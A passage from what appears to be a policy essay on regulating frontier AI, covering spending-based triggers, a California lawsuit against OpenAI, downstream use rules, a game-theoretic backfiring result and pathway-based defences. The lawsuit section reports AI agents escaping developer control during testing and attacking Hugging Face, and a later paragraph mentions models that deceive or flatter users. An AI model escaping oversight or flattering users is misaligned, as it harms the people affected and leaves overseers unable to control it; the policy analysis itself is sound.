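The obvious way to evade such a law is to divide the spending among several subsidiaries. Courts already deal with this in banking and labour law, and it would be hard to hide with so few companies at the frontier. A more serious weakness is that dangerous abilities may spread to models from smaller or foreign developers. Downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones in cyber skills, and a US law has little power over a Chinese company. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this problem beyond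 making vital infrastructure harder to damage.

The spending trigger is also hard to define. It counts spending on models meant to match or surpass "typical human cognition", and accountants and lawyers could argue for years about what that phrase covers. The trigger also ignores how careful a company is, so a reckless one that spends $900 million a year would escape it.

Close supervision of a few companies also gives a government influence over them, which matters for the political pathway. How much influence depends on what the law requires, and the proposal leaves that open. The requirements could range from publishing safety information to inspections as intensive as those at nuclear power plants.

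### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, four months after the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is about how the company behaved. It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

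No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). That may be true, but it doesn't rebut the claim that OpenAI's own monitoring failed.

The case shows that focusing on the developer can cover harm that rules about release or use would not. A rule about releasing models would not have covered the attack, because it happened during testing and one of the models involved was never released. A rule about customers' use would not have applied either, since there was no customer. The state also didn't need to define a dangerous model, because it relied on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances.

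A lawsuit comes after the harm, however, and other companies may wait years for a court to decide what counts as adequate monitoring. The penalties may also be small. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, which would total $400,000 if each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant. A court could count violations in a way that makes the total much larger. The state is also seeking orders to change OpenAI's practices and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and those could cost the company far more.

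### Rules for users and downstream firms

Rules on use are appealing because the same model can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another. They also leave developers free to experiment. But they can burden very many people. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems with a material effect on people's access to jobs, loans or other services. A company that advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed a plan and an assessment, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Rules on use also do little about a model that deceives its users.

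Weak rules on use can even make products less safe. Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari showed this in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), using a game-theoretic model in which a developer builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist firm adapts it for customers. Both can spend money on safety, and they share the revenue.

Suppose that without any law the developer would bring the system to 4 on a safety scale and the firm would raise it to 6, because customers will pay for some safety. A new law requires the firm, but not the developer, to reach at least 5. The developer can now stop at 2, knowing that the firm has to make up the difference. The firm has more work to do than before, so it stops at the legal minimum of 5, leaving the product less safe than it would have been without the law.

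The numbers are invented, but the mathematical result holds across a wide range of assumptions. Laufer and colleagues also found that suitable standards for both companies can leave both better off, because each can rely on the other to do its share. Nobody has shown how often this backfiring occurs in real markets, where developers also worry about lawsuits and their reputation. The result is a reason to be wary of weak rules that apply only downstream, but it doesn't show that strict ones would fail.

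### Organising the work by pathway

Policymakers who start from a pathway can choose defences that fit it. DNA suppliers can check orders, hospitals can rehearse working without their computers, and a finance ministry can plan for lower revenue from wage taxes. The experts in these defences are mostly virologists, network engineers and tax officials, few of whom work for AI companies. These defences work against models from any country, and many would be useful even if AI progress stopped.

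The main drawback of aiming rules at pathways is that each pathway tends to get its own team. A biology team and a cyber team may each track the knowledge that matters for their subject, while nobody is responsible for an agent's growing ability to work unaided, which affects both subjects.

Separate teams can also reject a worthwhile safeguard. Suppose that vetting a model's users costs $50 million a year and prevents expected losses of $30 million from cyberattacks and another $30 million from biological attacks. Each team would find it too expensive, although the combined benefit is $60 million.

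The opposite mistake is double counting, where both teams cite the same deaths when they ask for money. Yet neither team may check what would happen if an outbreak and a cyberattack occurred at the same time. They would find out from a joint exercise, but someone has to be responsible for organising it.

Any list of pathways also leaves out some harms. A model that flatters its users into worse decisions could pass every biology test, cyber test or other check designed for a listed harm. Regular reports like those Ball and Ramakrishnan propose would help, because a developer would have to disclose a dangerous new tendency even if it fell outside every team's pathway.
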